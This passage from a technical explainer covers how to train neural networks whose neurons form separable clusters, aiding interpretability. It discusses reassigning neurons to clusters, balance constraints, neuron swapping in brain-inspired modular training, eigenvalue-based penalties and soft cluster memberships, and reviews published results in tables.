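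In the example, gradient descent could exchange neurons 2 and 3 gradually by moving their weights in a straight line towards each other's values. Under the first labels, C would rise throughout, from 0.5 at the start to 0.73 halfway and 0.89 at the end. But halfway, both neurons would have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so the layer would have only three distinct neurons. If the task needs four, the cross-entropy would rise before it falls. Large networks seem to have the same problem. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, cite an earlier finding that the loss rarely stays low along the straight path between a network and a randomly reordered copy. Changing the labels instead avoids this rise in loss, because the weights do not move.

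A spare neuron in the right cluster, one whose outgoing weights are all zero, provides a way around the obstacle. Its incoming weights can change to match those of the badly placed neuron, and the outgoing weights can then shift gradually from that neuron to the spare one, all without changing the network's function. Zhao and colleagues describe a related theorem. If a tanh network has no superfluous neurons, adding one neuron to each layer joins all the reordered copies of a solution into a single connected set.

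Wide networks should therefore get stuck less often, although gradient descent may still not find the way out. While a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy gradient doesn't push them to match another neuron's.

### Predictions and a first test

When a network is trained from scratch with equal cluster sizes and a penalty only on the weights between hidden layers, fixed and learned labels should reach about the same C at the same accuracy. Learned labels may get there faster, and may do better in narrow networks with few spare neurons. If they kept a large advantage in wide networks, that would mean local minima are a bigger obstacle than the argument implies.

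In fine-tuning, labels that fit the existing weights should preserve more accuracy at the same C, especially in short runs. The advantage should shrink with longer training, which gives the network time to recover. If there is no advantage even in short runs, the original weights probably had little cluster structure.

Adnan and colleagues tested something close to these predictions, although their method is not a clusterability penalty. They pruned one trained network to get a mask, a list of the connections to keep. They then trained a second network from a different random start, using the mask either unchanged or reordered to match the second network's neurons. They applied the mask either from the start of training or after some epochs of ordinary training. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs, for a residual network with 97% of its weights removed, on CIFAR-100, an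 image dataset with 100 classes.

| Ordinary training first | Unchanged mask | Reordered mask | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.40% | 69.08% | 0.68 |
| 10 epochs | 69.26% | 71.41% | 2.15 |
| 25 epochs | 69.06% | 71.49% | 2.43 |
| 50 epochs | 68.67% | 71.92% | 3.25 |
| 100 epochs | 68.42% | 72.20% | 3.78 |

Consistent with the argument, reordering made little difference at the start and more once the neurons had roles. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the gap at 90% sparsity also grew with later starts, from 0.76 points at epoch 10 to 2.94 at epoch 50, but it did not grow steadily at 80% or 95%.

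The comparison with clusterability penalties is loose because a mask removes individual connections all at once, while a penalty gradually shrinks whole groups of weights. Adnan and colleagues also found the reordering by training both networks to the end, so even the runs with no ordinary training used information about how the second network would develop.

Golechha and colleagues found that the length of ordinary training before the penalty did not affect their results. The column for the unchanged mask may help explain why. With that mask, the network gained almost nothing from its earlier training, so accuracy hardly depended on the starting point, whereas the same training added about 3 points with the reordered mask. Arbitrary clusters could waste early training in the same way. If so, labels fitted to the weights might have improved Golechha and colleagues' results when the penalty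 started later.

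## How can neurons be moved between clusters in discrete steps?

A training program can move neurons in discrete steps by reclustering the whole network at intervals, or by testing neurons one at a time and changing a neuron's label whenever that lowers the penalty. Either method needs a rule that keeps the clusters balanced. Periodic reclustering does not seem to have been tried with a clusterability penalty. There is more evidence for swapping pairs of neurons, but it comes from experiments with penalties on long connections, and the benefit looks modest.

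### The one-cluster collapse

If nothing limits the size of a cluster, the easiest way to reach C = 1 is to give every neuron the same label. The gradient of C is then zero for every weight, so the penalty no longer affects training, and the weights are as entangled as before.

Tiny groups cause a less obvious failure: a group with no outside edges contributes zero to the n-cut however small it is, even after dividing by volume. Filan and colleagues retrained some networks because the n-cuts were near zero, which happened with L2 regularization (weight decay). They used 12 clusters, and the n-cut sums one non-negative fraction per cluster, so all 12 fractions must have been near zero. Weight decay may have produced such groups accidentally by shrinking the weights of neurons that the task hardly used. With a learned assignment and a penalty on the n-cut, disconnecting a few neurons would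 directly lower the training loss. When Filan and colleagues penalize eigenvalues, they also normalize the weights to make sure the resulting clusterability is meaningful.

### When to move a single neuron

The rule for moving one neuron follows from the definition of C. Take an input neuron i in cluster A, and let s<sub>A</sub> be the total squared weight between i and the output neurons in A. Define s<sub>B</sub> in the same way for another cluster B. If i moves from A to B, the squared weight inside clusters changes by s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>, and the total S stays the same, so

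$$\Delta C = \frac{s_B - s_A}{S}$$

The neuron should therefore move when its squared weight to another cluster exceeds its squared weight to its own cluster. The move lowers the loss by exactly λΔC.

In the 4 × 4 example under the first labels, input 2 has 1 unit of squared weight to its own cluster and 8 to the other. Moving it to the other cluster raises C by 7/36, from 0.50 to 0.69. Moving input 3 the other way raises C by the same amount, to 0.89. These two moves reach the better labels, although the input clusters contain one and three neurons between the moves.

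When a hidden neuron has one label for two matrices, the test for moving it must add the changes in C from its incoming and outgoing weights. Each change is divided by the total squared weight of its matrix, so the same amount of squared weight counts for more in the matrix with the smaller total.

The test takes little computation, because multiplying the matrix of squared weights by a table of labels gives the sums for every neuron in a layer, which is about as much work as passing k examples through that layer. Moving neurons in different layers at the same time can fail, though. Suppose an input neuron in cluster A and an output neuron in cluster B connect only to each other. Moving either one into the other's cluster would help, but moving both at once leaves them in different clusters, and the next round moves them back. Moving neurons one layer at a time avoids this.

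Without a balance constraint, the same rule can cause the one-cluster collapse. For example, a layer might have 64 inputs, 64 outputs and normally distributed weights with no cluster structure. If the output clusters contain 40 and 24 neurons, about 92% of the input neurons have more squared weight to the larger cluster because it has more neurons. The rule moves all of these input neurons to that cluster, and in the next pass it moves nearly every output neuron there too. C then approaches 1 although no weight has changed.

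### Keeping the clusters balanced

The simplest balance constraint fixes the cluster sizes and allows only swaps. If neuron i in A changes places with neuron j in B, the change in C is the sum of their separate changes, because neurons in the same feedforward layer do not connect to each other. A swap can therefore improve C even if one of the two changes makes it slightly worse. With two equal clusters and fixed output labels, the best input labels come from ranking the inputs by how much more squared weight they have to cluster 1 than to cluster 2, then putting the top half in cluster 1. In the example, this immediately gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

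Fixed cluster sizes prevent the program from finding sizes that suit the task better. A minimum size leaves more freedom, but the analyst has to choose it.

If many neurons are inactive, equal cluster sizes also don't guarantee that the computation is spread across clusters. Suppose a layer of 64 neurons has four clusters of 16, but only 16 neurons have weights that matter. Swaps can gather those 16 in one cluster. C is then close to 1, but all the computation happens in that cluster.

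A balance constraint based on weight avoids this problem. One option is to subtract the score that the clusters would get by chance:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = C - \sum_{c} a_c b_c$$

Here a<sub>c</sub> is the share of the total squared weight attached to the input neurons of cluster c, and b<sub>c</sub> is the share attached to its output neurons. Graph researchers call this kind of score modularity. With everything in one cluster, the adjusted score is 1 − 1 = 0. Two perfectly separate clusters with half the weight each score 0.5. If one has 1% of the weight and the other has 99%, the score is about 0.02.

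With this change, a neuron belongs in the cluster c for which its share of squared weight to c, minus b<sub>c</sub>, is largest. In the unstructured layer above, an average input neuron has 62.5% of its squared weight to the larger cluster, but that cluster also has about 62.5% of the layer's total. The neuron therefore gains nothing by moving, and the collapse does not start.

### Periodic reclustering

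Single moves can get stuck. Imagine a tightly connected group of neurons that the labels split down the middle, with each neuron slightly more strongly connected to its own half. No neuron gains by moving alone, although moving half the group together would bring all its weight inside one cluster. Clustering the whole network again can make such a joint move. As an addition to the training procedure for fixed clusters, it would work like this:

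1. Train for T steps on the cross-entropy minus λC, using the current labels.
2. Cluster the current weights again, for example with spectral clustering, under a balance constraint.
3. Rename the new clusters so that they match the old ones as closely as possible.
4. Compare both sets of labels on the same weights. Keep the new labels only if they give a higher C, then return to step 1.

The renaming is necessary because a clustering algorithm numbers its clusters arbitrarily. Suppose two clusters of 32 neurons exchange two neurons each. If the algorithm also switches the clusters' names, 60 of the 64 neurons appear to have moved, although only four did. With four clusters, a program can try all 24 ways of renaming them. With 12 clusters there are about 479 million ways, but standard assignment algorithms find the best match without trying them all. If the program clusters each layer separately,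 it also has to match the names between layers, because C depends on which input cluster goes with which output cluster.

Step 4 guards against bad clusterings. Spectral clustering is approximate, and its k-means step starts from random points, so it can return different labels for the same weights. Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable for large ImageNet networks and increased the number of random starts from 10 to 100. A program that accepted every new clustering would sometimes move neurons even when the new clustering was no better, and each move reverses the penalty's effect on some weights.

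The choice of T matters because the penalty soon makes the weights fit even a poor cluster assignment. Suppose a neuron has twice as much squared weight to another cluster as to its own. If the penalty shrinks cross-cluster weights by 1% per step, the two amounts become equal in about 35 steps, even if the weights within the neuron's own cluster don't grow. If the first reclustering comes after 1,000 steps, the arbitrary labels may already fit the weights well. The task can slow this down by keeping useful weights large, but it would still be sensible to recluster just before the penalty begins and often in the early steps.

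No well-known study seems to have trained a clusterability penalty with this loop. Golechha and colleagues' workshop version comes close by clustering the weights after one epoch, but never repeats the clustering. The nearest examples of repeated or optimized grouping come from work on making networks run more efficiently.

### Regrouping in network compression

In *Structured Sparsification with Joint Optimization of Group Convolution and Channel Shuffle*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) combine a penalty on weights between groups with a discrete search for the groups. They aim to turn ordinary convolutions into group convolutions, in which each group of output channels receives input from only one group of input channels. With G groups, this divides the number of weights and the computation by G.

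The method starts with a matrix of connection strengths, where each entry is the norm of the filter slice between two channels. It then seeks orders for the input and output channels that put as much strength as possible into equal blocks along the diagonal. Finding the best pair of orders is NP-hard, so Zhang and colleagues alternate between them, optimizing one while keeping the other fixed. Each step is a linear programming problem. The linear program allows matrices with fractional entries, but at least one optimal solution is always a true reordering, so no rounding is needed.

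An L1 penalty then shrinks the strengths outside the blocks, with a smaller coefficient for each finer level of division. After training, the program deletes the weights outside the blocks and fine-tunes the network. All blocks have the same size, so the groups cannot collapse into one as long as the program requires more than one block.

Zhang and colleagues report a negligible loss of performance on image classification. Their method is probably the closest published work to a clusterability penalty with discrete reassignment, but it does not aim for clusters that continue through the network. Each layer has its own grouping, and the learned reordering is meant to let information pass between groups from one layer to the next. This mixing is useful for compression but would defeat the purpose of clustering for interpretability.

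Ankit, Sengupta and Roy (2017), in *TraNNsformer*, repeat the clustering during training. They design networks for memristive crossbars, small grids of circuit elements that each store a block of weights. A crossbar takes up the same area whether or not all its positions are in use, so scattered connections waste space. After each epoch, if the training error has fallen, their program removes connections that matter little for accuracy and runs spectral clustering on the connections that don't yet belong to a cluster. It splits any cluster that is too large for a crossbar. Once few unclustered connections remain, it begins to remove whole clusters.

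The resulting networks used 28% to 49% less area than networks pruned without regard to clusters, with no loss of accuracy. Ankit and colleagues also argue that clustering only after training leaves too many connections outside the clusters, which supports clustering during training. However, they measure hardware use, not how separate the clusters are, and one output neuron's connections can be spread over several clusters. Their program reclusters only what remains outside the clusters, so an early mistake can persist unless the program later deletes the whole cluster.

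### Swapping neurons in brain-inspired modular training

The best-known method that moves neurons during training is Liu and colleagues' brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). It gives each neuron a position instead of a cluster label, and penalizes connections more when the neurons they join are farther apart.

In the basic version, each layer is a horizontal row of evenly spaced neurons, of width A, and neighbouring rows are a distance y<sub>*</sub> apart. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus y<sub>*</sub>. The connection cost is

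$$\ell^w = \sum d \, |w|$$

summed over all weights in the network. The training loss is the prediction loss plus λ times this cost, along with a similar cost for the biases. When A = 0, all connections have the same length and the cost is an ordinary L1 penalty.

Gradient descent changes the weights, and every 200 steps the program also tries to swap neurons:

1. Give each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights.
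2. Select the k neurons with the highest scores in each layer. This k counts the neurons to try, not clusters, and is 6 or 30 in the experiments.
3. For each selected neuron, calculate how the connection cost would change if it traded places with each other neuron in its layer.
4. Make the swap that lowers the cost most, if any swap lowers it.

For L layers of n neurons, this takes O(nkL) computations, while the neurons in a single layer can be ordered in n! ways. The formula experiments ran for 20,000 steps with k = 6, so each layer had about 100 rounds and at most about 600 swaps.

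The importance score directs the search to strong neurons, which may not be the badly placed ones. A weak neuron moves only if a strong one takes its place. With cluster labels, the program could instead rank neurons by s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>, which directly measures the benefit of moving each one.

BIMT becomes a penalty on clusters if the distances take only two values. Let d = 0 for two neurons in the same cluster and d = 1 for two neurons in different clusters. Every weight inside a cluster then drops out of the sum, which leaves

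$$\ell^w = \sum_{\text{cross-cluster}} |w|$$

The cost is an L1 penalty on cross-cluster weights, plus an ordinary L1 penalty on all weights if y<sub>*</sub> is above zero. Swapping two neurons in different clusters exchanges their labels and keeps the cluster sizes the same. In the 4 × 4 example, swapping inputs 2 and 3 lowers the cost from 10 to 4.

Unlike −λC, the L1 penalty also falls when all the weights shrink together, and it does nothing to enlarge weights inside clusters.

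Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, extended BIMT to recurrent networks, in which hidden neurons feed back into each other. They placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple cognitive tasks. As in the original method, the swaps are meant to get training past local minima. For clusters in a recurrent layer, the swap rule must be changed to exclude any weight between the two swapped neurons from the gain, because that weight crosses the cluster boundary both before and after the swap.

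In the trained network, neurons with similar functions were close together. The researchers compared this pattern with 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. The BIMT network was clearly more local than chance, while networks trained with plain L1 or no regularization were not. Only about 100 of the 400 neurons were important, and they had gathered in the middle of the grid. A penalty with equal-sized clusters could likewise fill some clusters with inactive neurons, which is a good reason to balance clusters by weight. The experiment cannot show how much the swaps contributed, because it did not include a network trained with the distance penalty but without swaps.

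### Networks trained with and without swaps

Liu and colleagues made that comparison on a small regression problem, in which the network has to compute x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>4</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> from four input numbers. The graph of the network trained with both the distance penalty and swaps showed two clear parallel modules. Without swaps, some long connections remained. With swaps but no distance penalty in the loss, the graph was also fairly easy to read.

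If the loss contains only a plain L1 penalty, a swap changes how the network is drawn but not the prediction loss or the penalty. The clearer picture in that condition therefore probably comes from the layout, not from better-separated weights.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the test loss rose as they removed small weights. The distance cost did equally well with and without swaps, and both versions beat L1 alone. So swapping made the structure easier to see but did not make the network easier to prune. Even the visual difference may not come from swapping, because there is only one picture per condition and tiny changes to the initial weights can alter the final connections. In a separate test on modular addition, adding noise with a standard deviation of only 10<sup>−6</sup> to the initial weights changed the final connections noticeably.

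Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports numbers for the same conditions, but not for separation. He trained one MNIST network per condition and searched each network for a circuit, a small set of neurons responsible for detecting circles or straight lines. The table gives the gap between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, with 95% intervals. A smaller gap means the circuit captures the behaviour better.

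| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 |
| L1 and distance cost | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 |
| L1, distance cost and swaps | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 |

Adding swaps to the distance cost reduced the gap by 0.52 for circles and 0.14 for straight lines. Under plain L1, shown in the first two rows, swaps should have almost no effect apart from possible side effects on the optimizer, yet the gap fell by 0.39 for circles and rose by 0.31 for straight lines. Differences of this size can evidently arise between two training runs that should be equivalent. The intervals do not include this variation, because they come from resampling the test images for a single trained network. Nainani's results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from swapping or with none. The drawbacks were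 clearer, as the networks with swaps needed almost 1.5 times the memory and took much longer to train.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) ran the most relevant test in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, later published as *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They penalize long connections in a reinforcement learning agent's policy network, which chooses its actions. In a simple grid world, the policy developed two parallel modules, one for movement along each axis. They also relocate neurons during training, and tested the method with and without this step on policies with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

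Relocating neurons increased isolation, Soligo and colleagues' measure of how separate the modules are, but the increase was smaller when the penalty was strong. Relocation did not improve the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well a division of the neurons agrees with a reference division. Soligo and colleagues show the size of the effects on isolation and on return, the agent's total reward, only in plots.

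This pattern fits the prediction that moving neurons can help in narrow networks, which have few spare neurons. A strong penalty may produce most of the clustering without moving neurons, by removing misplaced connections and forcing the network to rebuild them elsewhere. If so, moving neurons would matter little at the λ of 20 or 40 that Golechha and colleagues used. But their score and optimizer settings are different, so this is only a rough expectation.

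Some of the benefit in Liu and colleagues' experiments may also come from moving inputs and outputs. On MNIST, they kept the pixels in place but let the outputs move, and the outputs for the digits 1 and 7 became neighbours. The regression problem especially favours input swaps, because its products pair x<sub>1</sub> with x<sub>4</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> with x<sub>3</sub>, and x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> start at opposite ends of the row. Bringing them together shortens the connections more than any rearrangement of hidden neurons could. A fair test of reassignment for a penalty on the weights between hidden layers should therefore swap only hidden neurons.

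## How can cluster membership be learned by gradient descent?

Gradient descent cannot learn cluster labels directly because it makes small changes and labels are discrete. A penalty can avoid labels by acting on the eigenvalues of the weight graph, or it can replace each label with a set of probabilities. A third option is to fix the clusters' positions and learn which neuron goes where. Filan and colleagues tested the eigenvalue penalty and got lower n-cuts, although the networks lost accuracy after pruning. The evidence for the other two designs comes from related methods with different aims.

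### Eigenvalues that show how easily a graph splits

The matrix whose eigenvalues Filan and colleagues penalize is the normalized Laplacian. Let A<sub>ij</sub> be the strength of the edge between neurons i and j, and let D be the matrix with each neuron's degree d<sub>i</sub> on its diagonal. In its symmetric form, the normalized Laplacian is

$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a matrix by one of its eigenvectors only rescales the vector, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. Here each eigenvector has one entry per neuron. Dividing neuron i's entry by √d<sub>i</sub> gives the neuron a coordinate f<sub>i</sub>, and the eigenvalue μ equals

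$$\mu = \frac{\sum_{\text{edges}} A_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i f_i^2}$$

So μ is small when strongly connected neurons have similar coordinates. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because every neuron can have the same coordinate. For the second eigenvalue, the degree-weighted average of the coordinates must be zero, so some neurons have positive coordinates and others have negative ones. This eigenvalue is small only if little weight connects the two groups.

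If the graph consists of k disconnected pieces, the first k eigenvalues are all 0. A small k-th eigenvalue means the graph is close to splitting into k pieces. Filan and colleagues base their penalty on the Cheeger inequalities, which make this precise for two pieces, and on a later extension to more than two.

In the 4 × 4 example, the first four eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The second eigenvector has the same positive value at inputs 1 and 3 and outputs 1 and 2, and the negative of that value at all the others. This split matches the better labels from the first section, but finding it required no initial labels. Its n-cut equals the second eigenvalue, 0.4. In general, the second eigenvalue cannot exceed the lowest possible n-cut for two clusters, and it is usually lower.

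### One step of the eigenvalue penalty

A training step works like this:

1. Build the weight graph from the current weights, and compute the eigenvalues to be penalized along with their eigenvectors.
2. Add the eigenvalues, multiplied by the penalty strength, to the cross-entropy.
3. Use the eigenvectors to calculate how each eigenvalue would respond to a change in each weight.
4. Update all the weights, then discard the eigenvectors.

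Step 3 relies on a standard result: the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to L<sub>sym</sub> is the eigenvector multiplied by its own transpose. If the coordinates are scaled so that Σd<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>² = 1, this gives

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial A_{ij}} = (f_i - f_j)^2 - \mu\,(f_i^2 + f_j^2)$$

The penalty therefore weakens edges between neurons with different coordinates and strengthens those between neurons with similar ones. In the example, the derivative is 0.08 for every cross-cluster edge and −0.02 for every edge inside a cluster. The derivative does not depend on the size of the weight, so the penalty, unlike −λC, acts much like an L1 penalty on cross-cluster weights.

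The program recomputes the eigenvectors at the next step. If a neuron's connections have shifted, its coordinate can cross zero, and the penalty then treats it as part of the other cluster. The program never stores this change as a label. However, the derivative formula requires distinct eigenvalues. In the example, the third and fourth are equal, so their eigenvectors are not unique and small changes in the weights could alter them a lot.

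Filan and colleagues also normalize the weights, which is necessary because of positive-scaling symmetry. In a ReLU network with several hidden layers, dividing a middle weight matrix and its biases by 100 and multiplying the next matrix by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. But without normalization, this weakens the middle edges so much that the graph almost splits into early and late layers. The second eigenvalue would then be close to 0, and the resulting clusters would be useless.

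The normalization goes through the hidden layers in order. It rescales each neuron's incoming weights and bias so that their squares sum to 2, then rescales the outgoing weights to compensate. Any leftover scale ends up in the last weight matrix.

### The test on small MNIST networks

Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues with a weight of 0.1. Training lasted ten epochs, followed by ten epochs of pruning. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without, and compared each one with 50 copies whose weights were randomly shuffled within each layer. The table gives averages, with n-cuts computed for 12 clusters, although the penalty encourages a split into at most four.

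| Penalty | Pruned | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks more clusterable than all 50 copies | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 88.8% | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut both before and after pruning. It did not reduce accuracy before pruning, but after pruning, the networks trained with the penalty misclassified 10.4% of the test images, compared with 6.6% for those trained without it. Pruning reduced test accuracy by 2.3 points in the ordinary networks and by 6.3 points in the penalized ones, so the two methods seem to draw on the same spare weights. Filan and colleagues say that little accuracy is lost, which understates the loss in the pruned networks.

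Before pruning, however, the networks trained with the penalty were less clusterable than their shuffled copies, which had the same weights in random positions. The average n-cut was 8.93 for the trained networks and 8.14 for the shuffled copies. Perhaps the penalty left each matrix with a few large weights and many tiny ones, since almost any arrangement of such weights splits fairly easily. L1 regularization has a similar effect. In Filan and colleagues' larger MNIST networks, it gave an n-cut of 9.06 before pruning, compared with 6.50 for the shuffled copies.

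Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalized networks are more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to their copies. The second claim holds only after pruning. Without pruning, the absolute n-cut still fell, which may be enough for an analyst who only wants less weight between clusters. But the unpruned result is poor evidence that the penalty organized the neurons into groups.

The networks were small because computing the eigenvalues was slow. A coding problem caused most of the slowness, but Filan and colleagues noticed it only when the paper was ready to publish, so the penalty may be practical for larger networks than they tried. They also mention failing to make convolutional networks more clusterable through regularization, but give no figures.

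### Soft assignments

A soft assignment keeps the clusters explicit. Let P<sub>ic</sub> be the probability that input neuron i belongs to cluster c, and let Q<sub>jc</sub> be the same for output neuron j. The probabilities for each neuron add up to 1. If the memberships are independent, neurons i and j are in the same cluster with probability

$$m_{ij} = \sum_c P_{ic}\,Q_{jc}$$

The expected cross-cluster squared weight is then ΣW<sub>ij</sub>²(1 − m<sub>ij</sub>), and the expected clusterability score is

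$$C_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, m_{ij}}{S}$$

where S is again the total squared weight. When every probability is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary C.

One training step on the cross-entropy minus λC<sub>soft</sub> changes both the weights and the memberships. For a weight, the gradient of C<sub>soft</sub> is 2W<sub>ij</sub>(m<sub>ij</sub> − C<sub>soft</sub>)/S. This is the formula for fixed clusters with a probability in place of the 0 or 1. For the memberships, the program stores an unrestricted number z<sub>ic</sub> for each neuron and cluster, and a softmax function turns each neuron's numbers into probabilities. Their gradient is

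$$\frac{\partial C_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_{ic}} = \frac{P_{ic}\,(s_{ic} - \bar{s}_i)}{S}$$

Here s<sub>ic</sub> is the expected squared weight between neuron i and cluster c, and s̄<sub>i</sub> is its average over the clusters, weighted by the neuron's current probabilities. A neuron becomes more likely to belong to the clusters it is most strongly connected to, which is a gradual version of the rule for moving single neurons.

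Suppose that in the 4 × 4 example the outputs keep their labels and input 2 starts with a probability of 0.5 for each cluster. With λ = 40 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of plain gradient descent raises input 2's probability for the second cluster, where most of its squared weight goes, to about 0.60.

These formulas have some awkward consequences:

- **Equal starting probabilities do not work.** If every neuron begins with the same probability for each cluster, both gradients are zero. The memberships need small random differences to get started.
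- **Undecided neurons may lose weight.** Suppose inputs 2 and 3 are both undecided, while inputs 1 and 4 have their correct labels. C<sub>soft</sub> is then 0.69, but m<sub>ij</sub> is only 0.5 for every weight of the undecided neurons, so the penalty shrinks all of these weights.
- **Decided neurons change slowly.** If input 2 had a probability of 0.99 for the wrong cluster, the gradient on its membership would be about 25 times weaker than at 0.5. An arbitrary early preference can therefore become hard to reverse.

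In graph clustering, *Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* (2025) counters early commitment to clusters by adding a small entropy term to the loss, which keeps the memberships uncertain for longer.

After training, each neuron normally gets its most probable label. The analyst should then recalculate C with these labels, because the result can differ from C<sub>soft</sub> if some neurons' probabilities are still split between clusters.

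### Balance terms from graph clustering

C<sub>soft</sub> is 1 when every neuron belongs to the same cluster with certainty, so soft assignments are also prone to the one-cluster collapse. Researchers who cluster graphs with neural networks have developed loss terms to counter it. In their work the graph is fixed, and a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges, computes the membership matrix P from data about each node.

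A well-known example is MinCutPool, which Bianchi, Grattarola and Alippi (2019) introduced in *Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling*. With one row of P for every node in the graph, its loss, as written in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026), is

$$-\frac{\text{Tr}(P^\top A P)}{\text{Tr}(P^\top D P)} + \left\| \frac{P^\top P}{\|P^\top P\|_F} - \frac{I_k}{\sqrt{k}} \right\|_F$$

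Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first part falls as more of the weight lies inside clusters. On its own it is useless, because it reaches its minimum of −1 when all nodes are in one cluster or when every node has the same probability for each cluster. The second part, the orthogonality loss, penalizes both of these trivial solutions. It is 0 when each node is assigned to one cluster with certainty and the clusters are equal in size. For either trivial solution it is √(2 − 2/√k), which is 1 when k = 4.

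DMoN, the method of Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2020) in *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, uses a gentler term:

$$-\frac{1}{2m}\text{Tr}(P^\top B P) + \frac{\sqrt{k}}{n}\left\| \sum_i P_i^\top \right\|_F - 1$$

P<sub>i</sub> is node i's row of probabilities, n is the number of nodes, and 2m is the sum of all degrees. The matrix B has entries A<sub>ij</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>/2m, so the first part of the formula rewards high modularity, the same kind of score as C<sub>adj</sub>. The rest, called collapse regularization, depends only on the expected cluster sizes. It is 0 when the sizes are equal and √k − 1 when one cluster contains every node, which is again 1 for k = 4.

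DMoN's collapse term penalizes moderate imbalance less than the orthogonality loss does. If 64 neurons form clusters of 40, 8, 8 and 8, the orthogonality loss is 0.70 and the collapse term is 0.32. With four clusters, the two terms penalize full collapse equally, so DMoN's is probably the better choice if the natural cluster sizes are unknown.

Like fixed cluster sizes, both terms can be satisfied by clusters full of inactive neurons, though the modularity part of DMoN gives some protection.

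*Bounded Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Neocosmos, Baptista and Ludwig, 2025) points out that published work gives no justification for preferring clusters of equal size, though in the paper's experiments a balance term seemed to produce more clusters. It rarely produced the requested number, k. The final step assigns each node to its most likely cluster, which may leave some clusters empty, so k is only an upper limit.

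Neocosmos and colleagues' solution is a constraint that sets a minimum number of clusters, l. It divides each node's probabilities by the largest of them, finds the highest resulting value in each cluster, adds up the l highest of these and subtracts the sum from l. The result is 0 when at least l clusters are each the most probable cluster for some node. A cluster counts even if it has only one node, so they recommend combining the constraint with a balance term.

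These methods would need testing before anyone relied on them in a clusterability penalty. On a fixed graph, only the memberships can change to reduce the loss, but during training the weights can change too, so there are more ways to satisfy a balance term without producing useful clusters.

### Blockout and SplitNet

Two older image-classification methods learned memberships together with a network's weights. Murdock, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Blockout*, wanted a network to discover which classes should share features. Each neuron can belong to several of the k clusters at once, with a separate probability for each. Every training step has four parts:

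1. For each neuron and cluster, draw at random whether the neuron is a member, using its current probability.
2. Multiply each weight by the number of clusters that its two neurons share, divided by k. Weights between neurons with no shared cluster become zero for this step.
3. Compute the classification loss and its gradients.
4. Update the weights and the probabilities. A neuron's probability for a cluster changes only if the neuron was in that cluster during this step.

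The loss contains no penalty on cross-cluster weights, so the clusters separate only if separation helps classification. Each neuron's probability of belonging to each cluster starts at 0.5. With six clusters, two neurons share at least one 82% of the time, so the network begins with little separation.

Murdock and colleagues compared learned probabilities with probabilities fixed at 0.5. They also tried a version that uses the learned probabilities directly, without random draws. The table gives the accuracy of each version and of a baseline with ordinary dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

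| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 93.52% | 64.32% | 73.88% |
| Random draws, probabilities fixed at 0.5 | 93.67% | 65.62% | 74.44% |
| Random draws, learned probabilities | 93.55% | 65.66% | 74.83% |
| No random draws, learned probabilities | 94.41% | 63.57% | 72.43% |

Learning the probabilities improved results by 0.39 points on ImageNet, made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and worsened results by 0.12 points on CIFAR-10. These are single figures with no measure of variation, so only the ImageNet gain deserves much attention. Most of the improvement over dropout came from the random block structure, whether or not the network learned the probabilities.

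The program draws new clusters at every step even when the probabilities are fixed, so no neuron has a permanent cluster. The comparison is therefore also not between a fixed and a learned assignment as defined here.

On ImageNet without random draws, the membership probabilities all rose towards 1, so every neuron joined every cluster and the separation disappeared. With random draws, some probabilities moved towards 0 and others towards 1, especially in later layers. Random draws may therefore help prevent this collapse, but Murdock and colleagues did not measure how much weight remained between clusters. The finished network uses the probabilities themselves to scale the weights, which shrinks most cross-cluster weights without removing them.

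The groups were not easy to interpret either. The great white shark and the tiger shark had cluster probabilities similar to each other but also to those of the drum, while the hammerhead shark belonged to completely different clusters.

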